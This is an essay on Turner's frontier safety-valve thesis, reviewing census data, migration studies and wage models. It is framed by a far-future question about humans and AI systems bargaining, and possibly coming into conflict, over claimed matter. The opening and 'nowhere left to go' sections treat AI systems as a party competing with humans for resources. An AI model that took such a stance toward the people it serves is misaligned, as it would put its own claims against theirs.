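# Did open frontiers reduce social conflict, and what happens to human–AI bargaining when the reachable universe is fully claimed?

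## The safety-valve claim, and why it is applied to space

The safety-valve thesis is the claim that open land lowers social conflict by giving discontented people somewhere to go. It is named after the valve that keeps a steam boiler from bursting by releasing pressure. Americans debated the idea for much of the nineteenth century, while the United States expanded west across land it was taking from Native peoples, and historians have debated it since. Frederick Jackson Turner gave the best-known version in 1893, when he attributed the country's character to its frontier and declared the frontier closed.

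Advocates of space settlement later applied the safety-valve idea to Mars and beyond. But any civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter. Humans and AI systems might get along while each can still expand into unclaimed galaxies, then come into conflict in the very distant future, when nothing unclaimed is left. How seriously to take that worry depends partly on whether open land ever reduced social conflict on the American frontier.

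### Turner and the census of 1890

Turner was a young, little-known historian from Wisconsin when he gave his paper in Chicago. Martin Ridge (1991), in *Frederick Jackson Turner and His Ghost*, calls his appearance there almost a historical accident, because the organisers had invited his former teacher, Herbert Baxter Adams, who suggested Turner instead. Adams believed that American institutions had grown from Germanic and Anglo-Saxon "germs". Turner argued in his paper that historians had paid too much attention to Europe and too little to the West.

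Turner, in *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (1893), began with a recent bulletin of the 1890 census, probably the *Extra census bulletin* of 1891 on population density. The Superintendent of the Census had written that the country had a frontier of settlement up to 1880, but that isolated settlements had now so broken up the unsettled area that "there can hardly be said to be a frontier line". Turner took this as the end of an era. He thought that free land, its steady retreat and the advance of settlers across it explained American development, and that the free land was now gone.

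Most of the essay is about character and institutions. Turner thought that each new strip of settlement returned Europeans to primitive conditions, and that repeatedly starting over had made Americans individualist, inventive and democratic. He did not use the phrase "safety valve", but he came close to the idea when he wrote that each frontier had been "a gate of escape from the bondage of the past" and that anyone could earn a decent living from free land while it existed. He was blunter in a 1903 essay, part of which circulates online as *Frontier Thesis (excerpt)* (2010). There he wrote that people could escape to the frontier whenever capital pressed on labour in the East, and that men "would not accept inferior wages" when they could take free land instead.

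Turner had some evidence. A governor of Virginia reported in 1717 that most people on the colony's frontier had come over as servants and moved out to cheap land when their terms ended, which is what we would expect if the frontier worked as a safety valve. Turner also saw a political effect in the older states. They were losing people to new western states that had entered the Union with broad voting rights, so they had to widen their own.

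Other details in the same essay fit the safety-valve claim less well. In 1824 a Virginian named Smyth complained that cheap western land was drawing the best people away from the seaboard states, a description that doesn't suggest the poor and desperate. Turner blamed frontier conditions for repeated agitation over paper money, up to the Populists of his own day. He also noted that settlers had won each frontier through a series of Indian wars, so any peace the valve brought to Boston or Philadelphia did not extend to the people already living on the land.

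Accounts of the census statement give different figures for how empty "unsettled" land had to be. The Census Office's *Compendium of the Eleventh Census* (1892) gives the official threshold, which counted land as unsettled if it had fewer than two inhabitants per square mile after the office subtracted towns of 8,000 people or more. Earlier censuses used the same threshold, and Turner gave the same figure. The Census Bureau's *Following the Frontier Line, 1790 to 1890* (2012) instead calls land with six or more inhabitants per square mile "generally settled", but a Bureau note on another version of that page gives the official threshold as two.

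The share of the country that counted as settled in 1890 depends heavily on the density threshold. At two people per square mile, the settled area was 1,947,285 square miles, or about 64 percent of the country outside Alaska. A threshold of six lowers the share to roughly 45 percent because it excludes a belt of grazing country and scattered farms, where the frontier population lived.

Over a third of the country was still "unsettled" in 1890, the year the frontier supposedly closed. The unbroken frontier line on the map had disappeared, but land remained available. The Census Office recorded that settlement had expanded by 377,715 square miles during the 1880s, more than in the decade before. Some of that expansion was already failing. Many settlers had moved into the dry western plains during a few wet years, and thousands of families left when the rain stopped. Kansas lost about 90,000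 people between 1888 and 1890.

The census classed some land as unsettled because it did not count the people who lived there. The official population total of 62.6 million left out people in Indian Territory and on reservations, who together with the inhabitants of Alaska numbered about 357,000.

### The older doctrine

Turner gave scholarly form to an argument reformers had been making for decades. Horace Greeley, the editor of the *New-York Tribune*, urged the unemployed of the eastern cities to go west and campaigned for the government to give them land. George Henry Evans, a labour editor who led a movement for free homesteads in the 1840s, argued that free land would also help workers who had no wish to farm. If enough others left, those who stayed would face less competition for jobs and could hold out for better pay. In 1862 Congress passed the Homestead Act, which offered settlers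 160 acres for a small fee and five years' residence.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who never saw America, had reached a similar view in the 1820s. In *The Philosophy of History*, he compared emigration across the Atlantic with an older escape inside Germany. Where guilds tightly controlled trade in the old imperial cities, people moved to a freer town nearby, from Hamburg to Altona or from Nuremberg to Fürth.

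*The Surprise of History* quotes a passage from Hegel's lectures arguing that a real state arises only once there are classes, a wide gap between rich and poor, and large numbers of people who can no longer meet their needs in the accustomed way. Hegel thought America was a long way from such tensions because "the outlet of colonization is fully adequate and permanently open", and the masses of people streaming into the Mississippi plains removed the main source of discontent. He also expected America to become comparable with Europe once its space had filled and its people began to press back on one another, so he did not really mean "permanently". His prediction about the frontier's closure is about seventy years older than Turner's paper.

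### Four links

The thesis is easier to test in pieces. It needs four things to be true:

1. People in distress leave for the open land.
2. Their leaving eases the position of those who stay.
3. That easing reduces conflict at home.
4. When the open land runs out, the effects go into reverse.

Each needs its own kind of evidence. Americans clearly moved west in great numbers. The Census Office reported that in 1880, more than 3 million of the 22 million people born in the Atlantic states were living in states further west. But this count doesn't show whether the movers were laid-off mill hands or farmers' sons with some money. Higher wages wouldn't prove that conflict fell either, since workers with more bargaining power may strike more often.

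It also matters whether the valve is direct or indirect. The direct valve provides relief when discontented workers move to open land themselves. The indirect valve helps workers who stay, because other people's departure, or the threat of it, raises wages. The servants in the Virginia governor's report are an example of the direct valve. Evans was counting on the indirect one, and Turner combined the two in 1903, describing both the worker who escapes and the worker who turns down a bad wage because escape is possible.

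The distinction can decide whether the thesis holds. Suppose no poor factory worker ever went west, because a farm cost too much to start. The direct valve would then have failed, but the indirect valve might still have worked if the people who did go were farmers who would otherwise have come to the city looking for jobs. The indirect valve depends mainly on whether the migrants' absence changed anything for workers in distress, and much less on whether the migrants were in distress themselves.

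The prediction about closure matters most for the far future, and it does not follow from the rest of the claim. Open land could have lowered conflict for a century without its loss raising conflict again, if something else, such as industrial growth, trade unions or the vote, was keeping conflict down by then. Closure may also be slow enough for people to adjust. "Reverse" could mean that conflict returns to the level a country would have had with no frontier at all, or that it rises above that level because people had grown used to having a way out and had built nothing to replace it.

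### From the prairie to Mars

In his 1970s book *The High Frontier*, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed large rotating habitats in orbit and compared them to the American West. Families would build small worlds of their own, as he thought had been easy a century earlier. The investor Peter Thiel, in his 2009 essay "The Education of a Libertarian", called outer space a "limitless frontier" that offered limitless escape from world politics. This is only part of the safety-valve thesis, because Thiel wanted a way out for people like himself and did not promise that their leaving would calm the society they left.

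Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer, gives the fullest version of the claim in *The Significance of the Martian Frontier* (1994), which borrows Turner's title and most of his argument. He wrote that the western frontier had kept labour permanently scarce back east, which raised wages and the dignity of work and pushed employers to invent labour-saving machines. He argued that Mars would do the same. Labour would be the most precious commodity there, Martian workers would earn more than workers on Earth, and people on Earth would see this and demand as much. This is the indirect safety valve over a greater distance, with the example of Martian wages partly replacing migration as the pressure on wages at home.

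Zubrin also argued that without a frontier, people come to believe that resources are fixed. He said this belief makes each person "ultimately the enemy of every other person", turns nations into enemies too, and leads to tyranny, war and genocide. He thought the belief was false, since people create resources by inventing uses for things, but he doubted that anyone could keep believing this without an open frontier.

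In Zubrin's account, conflict comes from what people believe about scarcity, so teaching accurate economics well could in principle prevent it. He gave no evidence that it could not, and little evidence that closed societies are more warlike than expanding ones. The expanding societies of the previous four centuries fought many wars.

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith (2024), in *Space Isn't the Final Frontier*, an article for *Foreign Policy* that *Majalla* reprinted, argue that space advocates rely on a view of history that historians have mostly abandoned. They quote William Cronon, a historian of the American West, who wrote in 1987 that half a century of attacks had left little of Turner's argument intact. They argue that Turner left out most of the people in the West, including Black and Chinese Americans and most women, and treated Native people as an obstacle. The region he thought of as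 self-reliant depended on Eastern money and the federal army. The Weinersmiths accept that some recent statistical work finds a small but lasting frontier effect on American attitudes. In that work, each extra decade a county spent under frontier conditions made support for welfare cuts about 1 percent more likely.

Much of this criticism is aimed at Turner's claims about character and democracy. One could reject all of those and still accept the safety valve, which is a claim about migration, wages and unrest. Historians also disputed the safety valve itself, and Ridge describes the journal *Agricultural History* as something of a battleground for it. But the general decline in Turner's reputation cannot settle that narrower dispute, and the decline has not been steady. By Ridge's account, criticism began in the mid-1920s and peaked during the Depression, then frontier history revived strongly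 after the Second World War before a new generation turned to race, class, gender and the environment.

Two of the Weinersmiths' points do address the safety-valve claim directly. The first is that new land can itself cause conflict. Some advocates of space settlement say that people fight over territory and that space has plenty of it. The Weinersmiths answer that Americans said the same of the West. But taking that land meant centuries of war with its inhabitants, and the dispute over whether to allow slavery in the new states helped bring on the Civil War.

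The second is cost. Homesteaders paid an $18 filing fee, around $700 in today's money. Elon Musk suggested in 2019 that moving to Mars might one day cost less than $500,000, and perhaps under $100,000, which would cover only the journey. Anyone who goes will be rich or chosen by the rich. As long as that holds, Mars looks hopeless as a direct safety valve for people in distress.

The political scientist Larry Arnhart thinks the Weinersmiths are half right. In *Mars Isn't Turner's Frontier* (2024), he points out that Cronon's conclusion was more favorable to Turner than the line they quoted. Cronon thought the word "frontier" was hopelessly muddled but judged Turner's general direction sound if free land is one case of what the historian David Potter had called abundance. The Weinersmiths do quote Cronon saying that the thesis may explain more than its critics allow, but they leave out the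 part about abundance. Potter had argued in 1954 that, before the free land ran out, industry and invention had already opened up resources as rich as the prairie. On that view, the closing of the land frontier was not critical, and Zubrin, who believes that human ingenuity creates resources, does not need Turner's thesis.

Kelly Weinersmith replied under Arnhart's post that Zubrin himself thinks a free and inventive society can exist only while it is expanding. Arnhart agreed that this is Zubrin's view but said that Zubrin is mistaken, which leaves Arnhart and Weinersmith closer to each other than either is to Zubrin.

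Dale Skran concedes even more, even though he writes for the National Space Society, a group that campaigns for space settlement. Skran (2024), in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, calls Turner an unhelpful guide, because conditions in space will differ so much from the American West, and irrelevant in any case. He also accepts that new land will not end war, because people fight over particular places, and says a thousand orbiting habitats would not have stopped the wars in Ukraine or Gaza. But he argues that persecuted minorities have often moved to escape their persecutors. He expects them to found many of the settlements in space, and thinks their leaving may reduce war on Earth. This is a version of the direct safety-valve claim, limited to the people with the strongest reasons to leave.

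### When there is nowhere left to go

All of these writers have in mind the next few centuries, when space would be an opening frontier. The far-future question is whether conflict rises once the unclaimed matter runs out, and what kind of bargain the parties can strike then. If humans and AI systems do spread outward, anyone unhappy with their share could, for a very long time, take something that nobody owned, which would usually be easier than fighting for something that somebody did. Nobody has observed anything like the end of that period, so the evidence has to come from models and from historical cases that resemble it in some respects.

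The reachable universe is all the matter that a spacecraft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could ever reach. It is limited because the expansion of space is carrying most observable galaxies away too fast for any ship to catch.

The reachable universe is fully claimed when every resource in it has an owner from whom no one else can profitably take it. A claim that its owner cannot defend therefore does not count. This condition is stricter than the one the census superintendent announced, which was about population density. Land can be nearly empty and still have an owner, or it can be home to people whose ownership nobody respects. Most of the "free" land in the American West was the second kind. Zubrin's description of medieval Europe is closer to a fully claimed universe. He wrote that there was plenty of forest and wild land, but the trouble was that somebody already owned it.

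An outside option is what a party gets if it walks away from a bargain. A labourer who could make $40 a year on a homestead will refuse a job that pays $30. If the homestead were gone and the best alternative were $10 of odd jobs, the same labourer might accept the $30. The availability of homesteads can therefore affect wages even if nobody goes west. Unclaimed galaxies would be a similar outside option in a bargain between humans and AI systems, for whichever side could reach and hold them.

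Fixed-sum division means sharing out a total that cannot grow, so a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another. Raw matter in a fully claimed universe is divided this way, but how much the owners benefit from their matter can still change. Two owners who want different things can both gain by trading, better technology can get more out of the same galaxy, and both sides lose whatever they use up in a fight.

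## Counts of who moved west: newspapers, farm costs and linked censuses

The direct valve worked only if discontented workers actually left for the open land. Historians began checking this in the 1930s, when the answer mattered to politicians. Clarence Danhof's *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941) lists President Franklin Roosevelt, Vice-President Henry Wallace and the economist Rexford Tugwell among those who had justified new economic legislation by arguing that free land, and with it labour's supposed safety valve, had disappeared. They reasoned that the government would have to help workers who could no longer go west, which assumed that workers had gone west before.

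### Newspapers, farm costs and a post mortem

Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison made the first serious search for wage earners who had moved west, in articles published in 1935 and 1936. They considered taking wage earners' names from one census and looking for the same people in the next, but gave this up because it meant searching "in the haystacks of succeeding enumerations" by hand. According to Joseph Ferrie's *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America* (1997), they instead searched western newspapers for the names of settlers who had come from a few New England cities. They concluded that urban labourers made up too small a part of the westward movement to show up.

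Local newspapers are a poor source for tracing labourers because they covered people who opened shops, ran for office or died after a long and respectable life. A former mill hand who rented forty acres might never have appeared in them. The search is decent evidence against a mass exodus of factory workers from those particular cities, but it could easily have missed a small, steady flow.

Murray Kane argued in 1936 that labourers had good reasons not to go west, since most were too poor to save for the journey and they did not know how to farm. Danhof added the cost of the farm itself in another 1941 paper, "Farm-Making Costs and the 'Safety Valve'". The standard minimum price of government land in the 1850s was $1.25 an acre, so 80 acres might cost only $100, or less if the land had long gone unsold. But a settler also had to break the soil, put up fences and a house, buy animals and tools,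 and eat until the first harvest. Danhof estimated a reasonable minimum of roughly $1,000. A common labourer earned about a dollar a day, or some $300 in a year with steady work, so the farm cost more than three years' wages. The Homestead Act of 1862 later removed the price of the land, but that was only a small part of the total cost.

Fred Shannon, a historian of American farming, rejected the theory in a 1945 article that he called a post mortem. He compared the growth of cities with the number of new farms between 1860 and 1900, and estimated that at least twenty farmers had moved to town for every industrial worker who moved to the land. He also estimated that ten farmers' sons had gone to the city for every one who came to own a new farm. These figures suggest that cities acted as a safety valve for the countryside.

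Shannon's ratio measures net movement, not the number of labourers who left. The cities were growing so fast that many workers could have gone west while twenty times as many farm people moved in. Economists later objected that it does not matter who moved, since any departures could raise wages in the East, but that is an argument for the indirect valve.

Ferrie thought the case against the direct valve was weaker than it looked, even before he had new data. Savings-bank records show that many common labourers put away substantial sums. Shannon himself accepted that many city workers were at most a generation away from the farm, so they may have known more about farming than Kane supposed. Tenants worked between 15 and 24 percent of the farms in four Iowa and Illinois counties that the historian Allan Bogue studied, and Ferrie took this to mean that a settler could start by renting rather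 than buying. Danhof's $1,000 was the cost of becoming an owner, and leaving the city cost a good deal less.

### Finding the same man twice

By the 1980s, indexes to the old census returns had made it more practical to do the search that Goodrich and Davison gave up. In this method, called linking, a researcher finds the same person in two censuses and compares where he lived, what he did and what he owned.

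Richard Steckel linked nearly 1,600 households between the 1850 and 1860 censuses and used them in several papers, including *Household Migration, Urban Growth, and Industrialization*. At the time only the 1850 census had indexes, one for each state, so he had to start with families in 1860 and work backwards. He used a child's birthplace to identify the state where the family had probably lived in 1850, so he could only include families with a child born by then. In his sample, 9.5 percent of the migrants to the frontier came from non-rural places, while 21.5 percent of the free population outside the West lived in towns of 2,500 or more.

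That is weaker support for Goodrich and Davison than it looks, because Steckel's method left out most of the people most likely to move. An unmarried labourer of 22, for example, could not be included. Only 3.7 percent of the men in his rural households were under 25 in 1850, compared with 47 percent of free males aged 10 to 65 in the whole country.

Ferrie could trace men forwards from 1850 because a national index to the 1860 census existed by the 1990s. He explains the procedure in *A New Sample of Males Linked from the Public Use Micro Sample* (1996) with the example of Sidney Briggs, who lived in Calhoun County, Michigan, in 1850. Ferrie gave every surname a code based on its sound, so that Briggs, Bragg and Brugge all became BRAG, and he cut first names to four letters. The 1860 index had four entries for BRAG, SIDN, and Ferrie's assistants looked up all four in the original returns.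 They ruled out the first man because he was the wrong age and the next two because they were born in the wrong state, and matched Briggs to the fourth. If a man had a family in 1850, his relatives' names had to agree as well.

This method works for uncommon names like Sidney Briggs but not for common ones like John Smith. To save money, Ferrie dropped nearly everyone whose name appeared more than ten times in the index, which removed over half of the 55,852 males he had started with. With a limit of ten candidates per name, his assistants had to look up about 40 entries for each successful match. With a limit of twenty, they would have needed about 157. He found 19 percent of the men with uncommon names, or 9 percent of the original group, which left him with 4,938 men.

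He could not find nine in ten of the men, many for ordinary reasons. Some had died, and others still lived with their parents and so were not indexed under their own names. The ages of the men he did find closely match the national population, but these men may not have been typical in other ways. Someone who drifted between boarding houses was presumably harder to find than someone with a fixed address, and may also have been more discontented.

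### Who went in the 1850s

Ferrie counted everything west of 90 degrees longitude as the frontier. The line runs from Wisconsin to near New Orleans, so his frontier includes Iowa, Texas and California but also Louisiana, which had been a state since 1812. He got similar results with two other definitions. Of the men who lived east of the line in 1850, 7.7 percent had crossed it by 1860.

City people were less likely than country people to move to the frontier. They made up 33 percent of the sample but only 24 percent of those who moved there. The gap was smaller among labourers, with 29 percent living in urban places in 1850, compared with 27 percent of the labourers who went west. So far, these figures are consistent with the critics' view.

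The result changed when Ferrie divided the urban places by size. Labourers from cities of 50,000 or more formed a larger share of the frontier migrants than of the sample, so they left for the frontier at a rate above the average of about one in thirteen over the decade. The safety-valve thesis is about these labourers, and earlier studies had mostly missed them.

Only 13 of the 358 frontier migrants in the sample were big-city labourers, and chance alone could easily have produced 7 or 20 in another sample of the same size. Another 11 were labourers from cities of between 10,000 and 50,000. Together these 24 men were under 7 percent of the migrants, so even if big-city labourers left unusually often, they were a small part of the westward movement. Rural labourers were a much larger group, with 108 migrants, though some may have been farmers' sons working on family land.

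Ferrie also compared men who were similar in age, family size, distance from the frontier and several other respects. Labourers in general were 2.9 percentage points less likely to move than craftsmen and white-collar workers. Labourers from places of 10,000 or more were 2.7 points more likely to move than craftsmen and white-collar workers from rural places. Both differences are large compared with the average of 7.7 percent. But the second disappeared when he accounted for how much wealth each man could expect to gain by moving. City labourers may have left more often because they stood to gain more, which would fit the thesis well. The estimate that accounts for expected gains is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the original one.

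Movers' real-estate wealth grew faster than that of comparable men who stayed, by 0.451 in logarithms. Ferrie reads this as 45 percent, but it converts to about 57 percent. The margin of error runs from about 7 percent to about 130 percent, so it is fairly certain that movers gained more real-estate wealth, but not how much more. The measure also leaves out savings, tools and livestock, because the 1850 census recorded only real estate. A man who sold everything else he had to buy a field in Iowa would therefore appear to have grown richer even if his total wealth had not changed.

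Even a reliable gain would not prove that moving made people richer, because people chose whether to move. The most energetic men may have been the ones who left, and they would have done well anywhere. Economists call this problem selection. Ferrie used a statistical model to estimate how movers and stayers would each have done in the place they did not choose. He found that the movers were negatively selected, meaning that they would have built up wealth more slowly than the stayers whether both groups had remained in the East or both had gone west.

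This is probably the paper's most favourable result for the thesis, because it suggests that the frontier drew people with poor prospects at home. It fits poorly with the complaint of Smyth, the Virginian Turner quoted, that the West was taking the best people. But the model needs factors that affect whether a man moves without affecting how fast his wealth grows, and Ferrie used distance from the frontier, family size and whether the man had already moved between states. Family size is a doubtful choice, because a father of six probably saves less than a bachelor wherever he lives.

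In the model, an extra 50 percentage points of expected wealth growth raised the chance of moving by only 1.2 percentage points. Most people who stood to gain a lot from the frontier stayed where they were.

### Did the door close in the 1860s?

Ferrie's smaller sample of 882 men for the decade after 1860 seems to show the safety valve closing. Among men who either stayed in the eastern cities or moved to a set of western states and territories, the share who moved fell from 9.3 percent in the 1850s to 5.4 percent in the 1860s. Movers in the 1850s gained an average of $650 in real estate, while those in the 1860s lost an average of $596.

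| | 1850s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|
| Where the men started | All places of 10,000 or more east of the line | Three counties near New York City |
| Movers in the sample | 20 | 16 |
| Share who moved | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Movers' average real estate at the start | $30 | $3,448 |
| Movers' average real estate at the end | $680 | $2,852 |

The two decades are hard to compare. The men in the 1850s came from cities all over the East, while those in the 1860s came only from Kings, Richmond and Suffolk counties in New York. Even if both groups had come from the same places, samples this small would produce a gap of that size by chance about one time in ten. The Civil War disrupted migration in the 1860s and raised prices, and these dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation.

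In the table, the movers of the 1850s started with almost no land, but those of the 1860s started with more on average than the neighbours they left behind, who had $2,432. With only 16 men in the average, one or two large landowners could have raised it. If so, the $596 loss may reflect a couple of bad property deals rather than what the frontier offered a labourer.

Better evidence for the same decade suggests that the frontier was still worth moving to after 1860, at least for people who wanted to farm and managed to get started. James Stewart's *Migration to the Agricultural Frontier and Wealth Accumulation, 1860-1870* (2006) follows households that moved to the frontier to farm. They were more likely than others to have been poor, landless and illiterate, and to have had young children. They also had below-average ability to build up wealth, as Ferrie had found for the 1850s, but their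 wealth grew quickly on the frontier, especially if they stayed a long time. These poor households did not necessarily come from cities, since a landless farmhand from Ohio would fit the description as well as a dock worker from Boston.

In *Economic and Geographic Mobility on the Farming Frontier*, Galenson and Pope studied Appanoose County, Iowa, between 1850 and 1870. Wealth there grew much faster than the national average, and early settlers were substantially richer than later arrivals. A frontier like this becomes less attractive to newcomers well before all the land is owned.

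City workers who went west didn't necessarily become farmers. Stewart's *Migration to U.S. frontier cities and job opportunity, 1860–1880* (2012) studies families who moved to the new western towns and finds that clerks, unskilled workers, immigrants and the poor were most likely to go. The hope of a job influenced their decision most, and moving did improve their chances of having one, considerably more for immigrants than for the native-born. Moving west therefore relieved distressed workers by giving them urban jobs. Turner's free land mattered to them only indirectly, because western towns depended on the farms around them. Ferrie defines the frontier purely by geography, so some of his 24 city labourers may also have moved from one city to another.

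### Millions of links

Computers can now do in an afternoon the census linking that used up Ferrie's research budget. The largest study is Ariell Zimran's *Internal Migration in the United States* (2024), which uses complete census records from 1850 to 1940 and follows native-born white men aged 18 to 40 at the start of each period. It covers every move between counties, most of which had nothing to do with the frontier.

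Zimran finds that about a third of the men changed county in every decade from the 1850s to the 1920s (between 31.5 and 35.7 percent), with no sign of the decline Turner expected once the frontier had gone. Moves did become shorter, and by the twentieth century migrants were much more likely than their neighbours who stayed to end up in towns and cities. Hall and Ruggles, in *Restless in the Midst of Their Prosperity*, note that Turner's critics had long thought urbanisation was the greater movement. If people needed an outlet after 1890, many apparently found one in cities such as Chicago and Detroit.

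Some of Zimran's results do support Turner's argument. In the 1850s, men from towns were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to move than similar men from the countryside. By the early twentieth century this difference had vanished or reversed. But rural places were never especially attractive as destinations, even in the nineteenth century, so many of the men who left towns must have gone to other towns.

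The movers were not especially poor either. From the 1860s on, men a typical step higher in occupational rank were only about 1.25 percentage points less likely to move, and over a third of all men moved. Zimran calls the selection neutral or slightly negative, so Americans who moved were not mainly people in distress. This does not contradict Ferrie and Stewart, since frontier migrants could have been poorer than migrants in general.

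Migration also fell when distress was greatest. In the 1930s the share of men who changed county dropped from 34.2 to 27.6 percent. People in a depression have less money to travel with and fewer jobs to travel to, so they are less able to move just when the safety-valve theory implies that more of them would. Some people did move from depressed cities to farms, in what other economists have called "moves of despair." But this was forty years after the frontier had supposedly closed, and they went to farms that already had owners rather than claiming free land.

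Zimran's work also raises a problem for all the earlier linked samples. When a researcher matches a man to the wrong namesake, the mistake usually looks like a move because the namesake lives somewhere else. Zimran estimates that about 15 percent of the links from the preferred computer method were false in the earliest decades, and about 5 percent with stricter rules. Ferrie's assistants checked the original returns by hand and may have done better. But even a 5 percent error rate would mean more than 200 wrong links in his sample, and just a few of those in Iowa or California would distort a group of 13. Single labourers were the most likely to be mismatched, because they had no wife or children whose names could confirm the link.

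The biggest gap in the linked censuses is their coverage of immigrants, who supplied much of the unskilled labour in the eastern cities. Zimran's paper leaves them out. Daniel MacDonald's *Internal Migration and Sectoral Shift in the Nineteenth-Century United States* (2021) uses linked samples of between 7,390 and 20,782 men, and in the largest only 3.4 percent were foreign-born, compared with about 14 percent of the population. Immigrants from the same country often shared a surname, which makes them hard to tell apart. If the most distressed city workers were Irish or German, the linked censuses have the poorest coverage of the people who matter most to the question of whether the frontier reduced conflict.

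MacDonald studies New England and finds much more movement into manufacturing towns than earlier studies had reported. Farm workers often took factory jobs when they arrived. The earlier studies had counted many mill villages as countryside because their population was thinly spread. MacDonald's finding supports Shannon's view that people moved mainly from farms to factories. But because the earlier studies counted mill villages as countryside, some of the "rural" people they recorded going west could have been factory workers.

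The linked samples therefore support the first step of the safety-valve thesis more than Shannon's work did. Poor and landless people did go to the frontier, and many did well there. There is little evidence that labourers from the big cities were prominent among them, and these labourers were never more than a small minority of all migrants.

Still, a small minority of migrants could have greatly affected conflict. A city might have become much quieter if the few hundred people most likely to organise a strike left, although their departure would barely show in the census. Thousands of labourers could also have left without affecting wages or tempers, if immigrants took their jobs and rooms the same month. The census recorded a man's age, birthplace, occupation and property, but not whether he was angry when he left or what happened at his old workplace afterwards.

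## The wage argument: how open land could help workers who stayed

Shannon's post mortem persuaded most historians to reject the safety-valve doctrine. The economists George Murphy and Arnold Zellner replied in "Sequential Growth, the Labor-Safety-Valve Doctrine and the Development of American Unionism" (1959) that it still had "more than a spark of vitality". Their paper and Ellen von Nardroff's 1962 article "The American Frontier as Safety Valve" moved the debate from the direct valve to the indirect one. All three argued that it hardly mattered whether the people who went west were mill hands.

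### Why it might not matter who moved

As Ferrie summarises their claim, western settlement must have kept wages in eastern cities higher than they would otherwise have been, unless the markets for labour and goods were both completely split by region and industry.

The labour half of the argument is that open land can raise wages through a chain of job changes, even for workers who stay. Suppose a farmer's son in western New York, who has never worked in a factory, would have gone to Buffalo for work, but cheap land draws him to Iowa instead. A Buffalo foundry now has one fewer applicant, so it offers slightly higher wages and hires a man from Albany. His old employer has to replace him, and so on, until a docker in New York City who has never thought of leaving finds it a little easier to ask for a raise. The chain breaks only if workers at some point in it can't or won't move between jobs.

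The other half of the argument is about prices. Lewis (1979), in *Explaining the Shift of Labor from Agriculture to Industry*, notes that new land could raise real wages (what a day's pay will buy) by making food cheaper, even if it drew nobody from the cities. A labourer who earns $300 a year and spends half of it on food would save $15 if food became 10 percent cheaper, which is as good as a 5 percent raise.

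The two halves of the argument can work against each other. Lewis modelled the American economy between 1869 and 1899 and concluded that new land and better farming together probably reduced the share of workers in agriculture. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so fewer farmers are needed unless the surplus is exported. The frontier may therefore have helped push farm people towards the cities, where they competed for jobs with the workers it was supposed to help. Those workers could still have eaten better because food was cheaper. In one version of Lewis's calculation, farm prices would have been about 19 percent higher without the growth in land and productivity, though new land accounts for only part of that difference.

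The argument also depends on investment staying behind when workers leave. If investors had moved their money to Chicago as fast as workers left Boston, the workers who stayed would have had no more machinery per head than before, and their wages might not have changed.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the West raised eastern wages, not by how much. Wages would be "higher than they would otherwise have been" whether the West raised them by 20 percent or by a hundredth of a cent. They could even have fallen, as long as they would have fallen further without the West. Ferrie says this view largely won the debate over whether the frontier mattered, but left open how large a gain it took to draw people west and how long the adjustment lasted.

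### Five leave and three arrive

The size of the wage gain depends on how many workers leave, how many newcomers replace them, and how strongly wages respond to the size of the workforce. In an invented town, 100 workers each earn $1 a day, and a 1 percent smaller workforce raises wages by 1 percent. When five workers go west, the wage rises to about $1.05. When three immigrants then fill some of the vacant jobs, the town has 98 workers and the wage falls back to about $1.02.

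Shannon's point about immigration matters here because the people who stayed got little relief if newcomers from Europe kept filling the places that westward migrants had left.

Defenders of the indirect valve can reply that $1.02 should be compared with what the wage would have been without the West, which need not be $1. If the three immigrants were coming to America anyway, a town with no frontier would have had 103 workers and a wage of about $0.97, so the West raised the wage by about five cents a day. If they came only because there were vacancies, the town would have stayed at 100 workers without the West, and the West raised the wage by two cents.

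The case is worse for the thesis if stories of free land drew eight immigrants across the Atlantic who then ran out of money and stayed in town. The workforce would then be 103 and the wage about $0.97, lower than if the frontier had never existed. All three kinds of immigrant surely existed, and the size of the indirect valve depends on their proportions, which we can't work out from the theory.

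Where immigrants settle also matters. Margo (1998), in *Labor Market Integration Before the Civil War*, built a model with a settled region and a frontier where labour is more productive. Extra workers who arrive in the settled region widen the wage gap and send more people west. Extra workers who go straight to the frontier narrow the gap, possibly until nobody from the settled region wants to move. A Norwegian farmer who went directly to Wisconsin never competed for a job in Boston, but he could still have weakened the safety valve by making Wisconsin less attractive to Bostonians.

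The assumption that wages rise 1 percent for each 1 percent of workers lost is a convenience and may be far too generous. Boustan, Fishback and Kantor studied migration between American cities in the Great Depression. They used bad weather and differences in federal relief spending to separate the effect of migrants from their tendency to choose thriving places. Arrivals barely changed residents' hourly earnings. But for every ten arrivals, about two residents moved away, two failed to get a relief job and two went from full-time to part-time work.

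If departures work the same way in reverse, the workers left behind would gain more in steadier work than in higher pay. That would still help them, but wage records would not show most of the benefit. The 1930s were unusual, with mass unemployment and government relief jobs, so wages in the 1850s may have responded more. If a 1 percent smaller workforce raised wages by only 0.2 percent, the five departures in the invented town would add a cent to the daily wage before any immigrant arrived.

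### Wages on the frontier before the Civil War

The best wage figures for the decades before 1860 come from records of what the US Army paid its civilian employees. Margo (2000) used them in *Geographic Aspects of Labor Market Integration before the Civil War* to compare real wages in four regions, after adjusting for the local cost of board. The frontier regions were the Midwest in the North and, in the South, the South Central region, made up of the newer states west of the Atlantic seaboard.

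| Real wages on the frontier compared with the settled East | 1820s | 1830s | 1840s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest over Northeast, common labourers | +32% | +36% | +15% | +17% |
| Midwest over Northeast, artisans | +76% | +59% | +26% | +30% |
| South Central over South Atlantic, common labourers | +13% | +21% | +14% | +12% |
| South Central over South Atlantic, artisans | +9% | +9% | +11% | +18% |

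A common labourer in the Midwest of the 1820s could buy about a third more with his wages than one in the Northeast, and a carpenter or blacksmith about three-quarters more. By the 1850s both advantages had shrunk by roughly half or more. Over the same period the Midwest's share of the northern workforce rose from 15 to 41 percent. Margo thinks migration is the main reason the gap narrowed, since the Midwest's relative wages fell as its share of workers grew.

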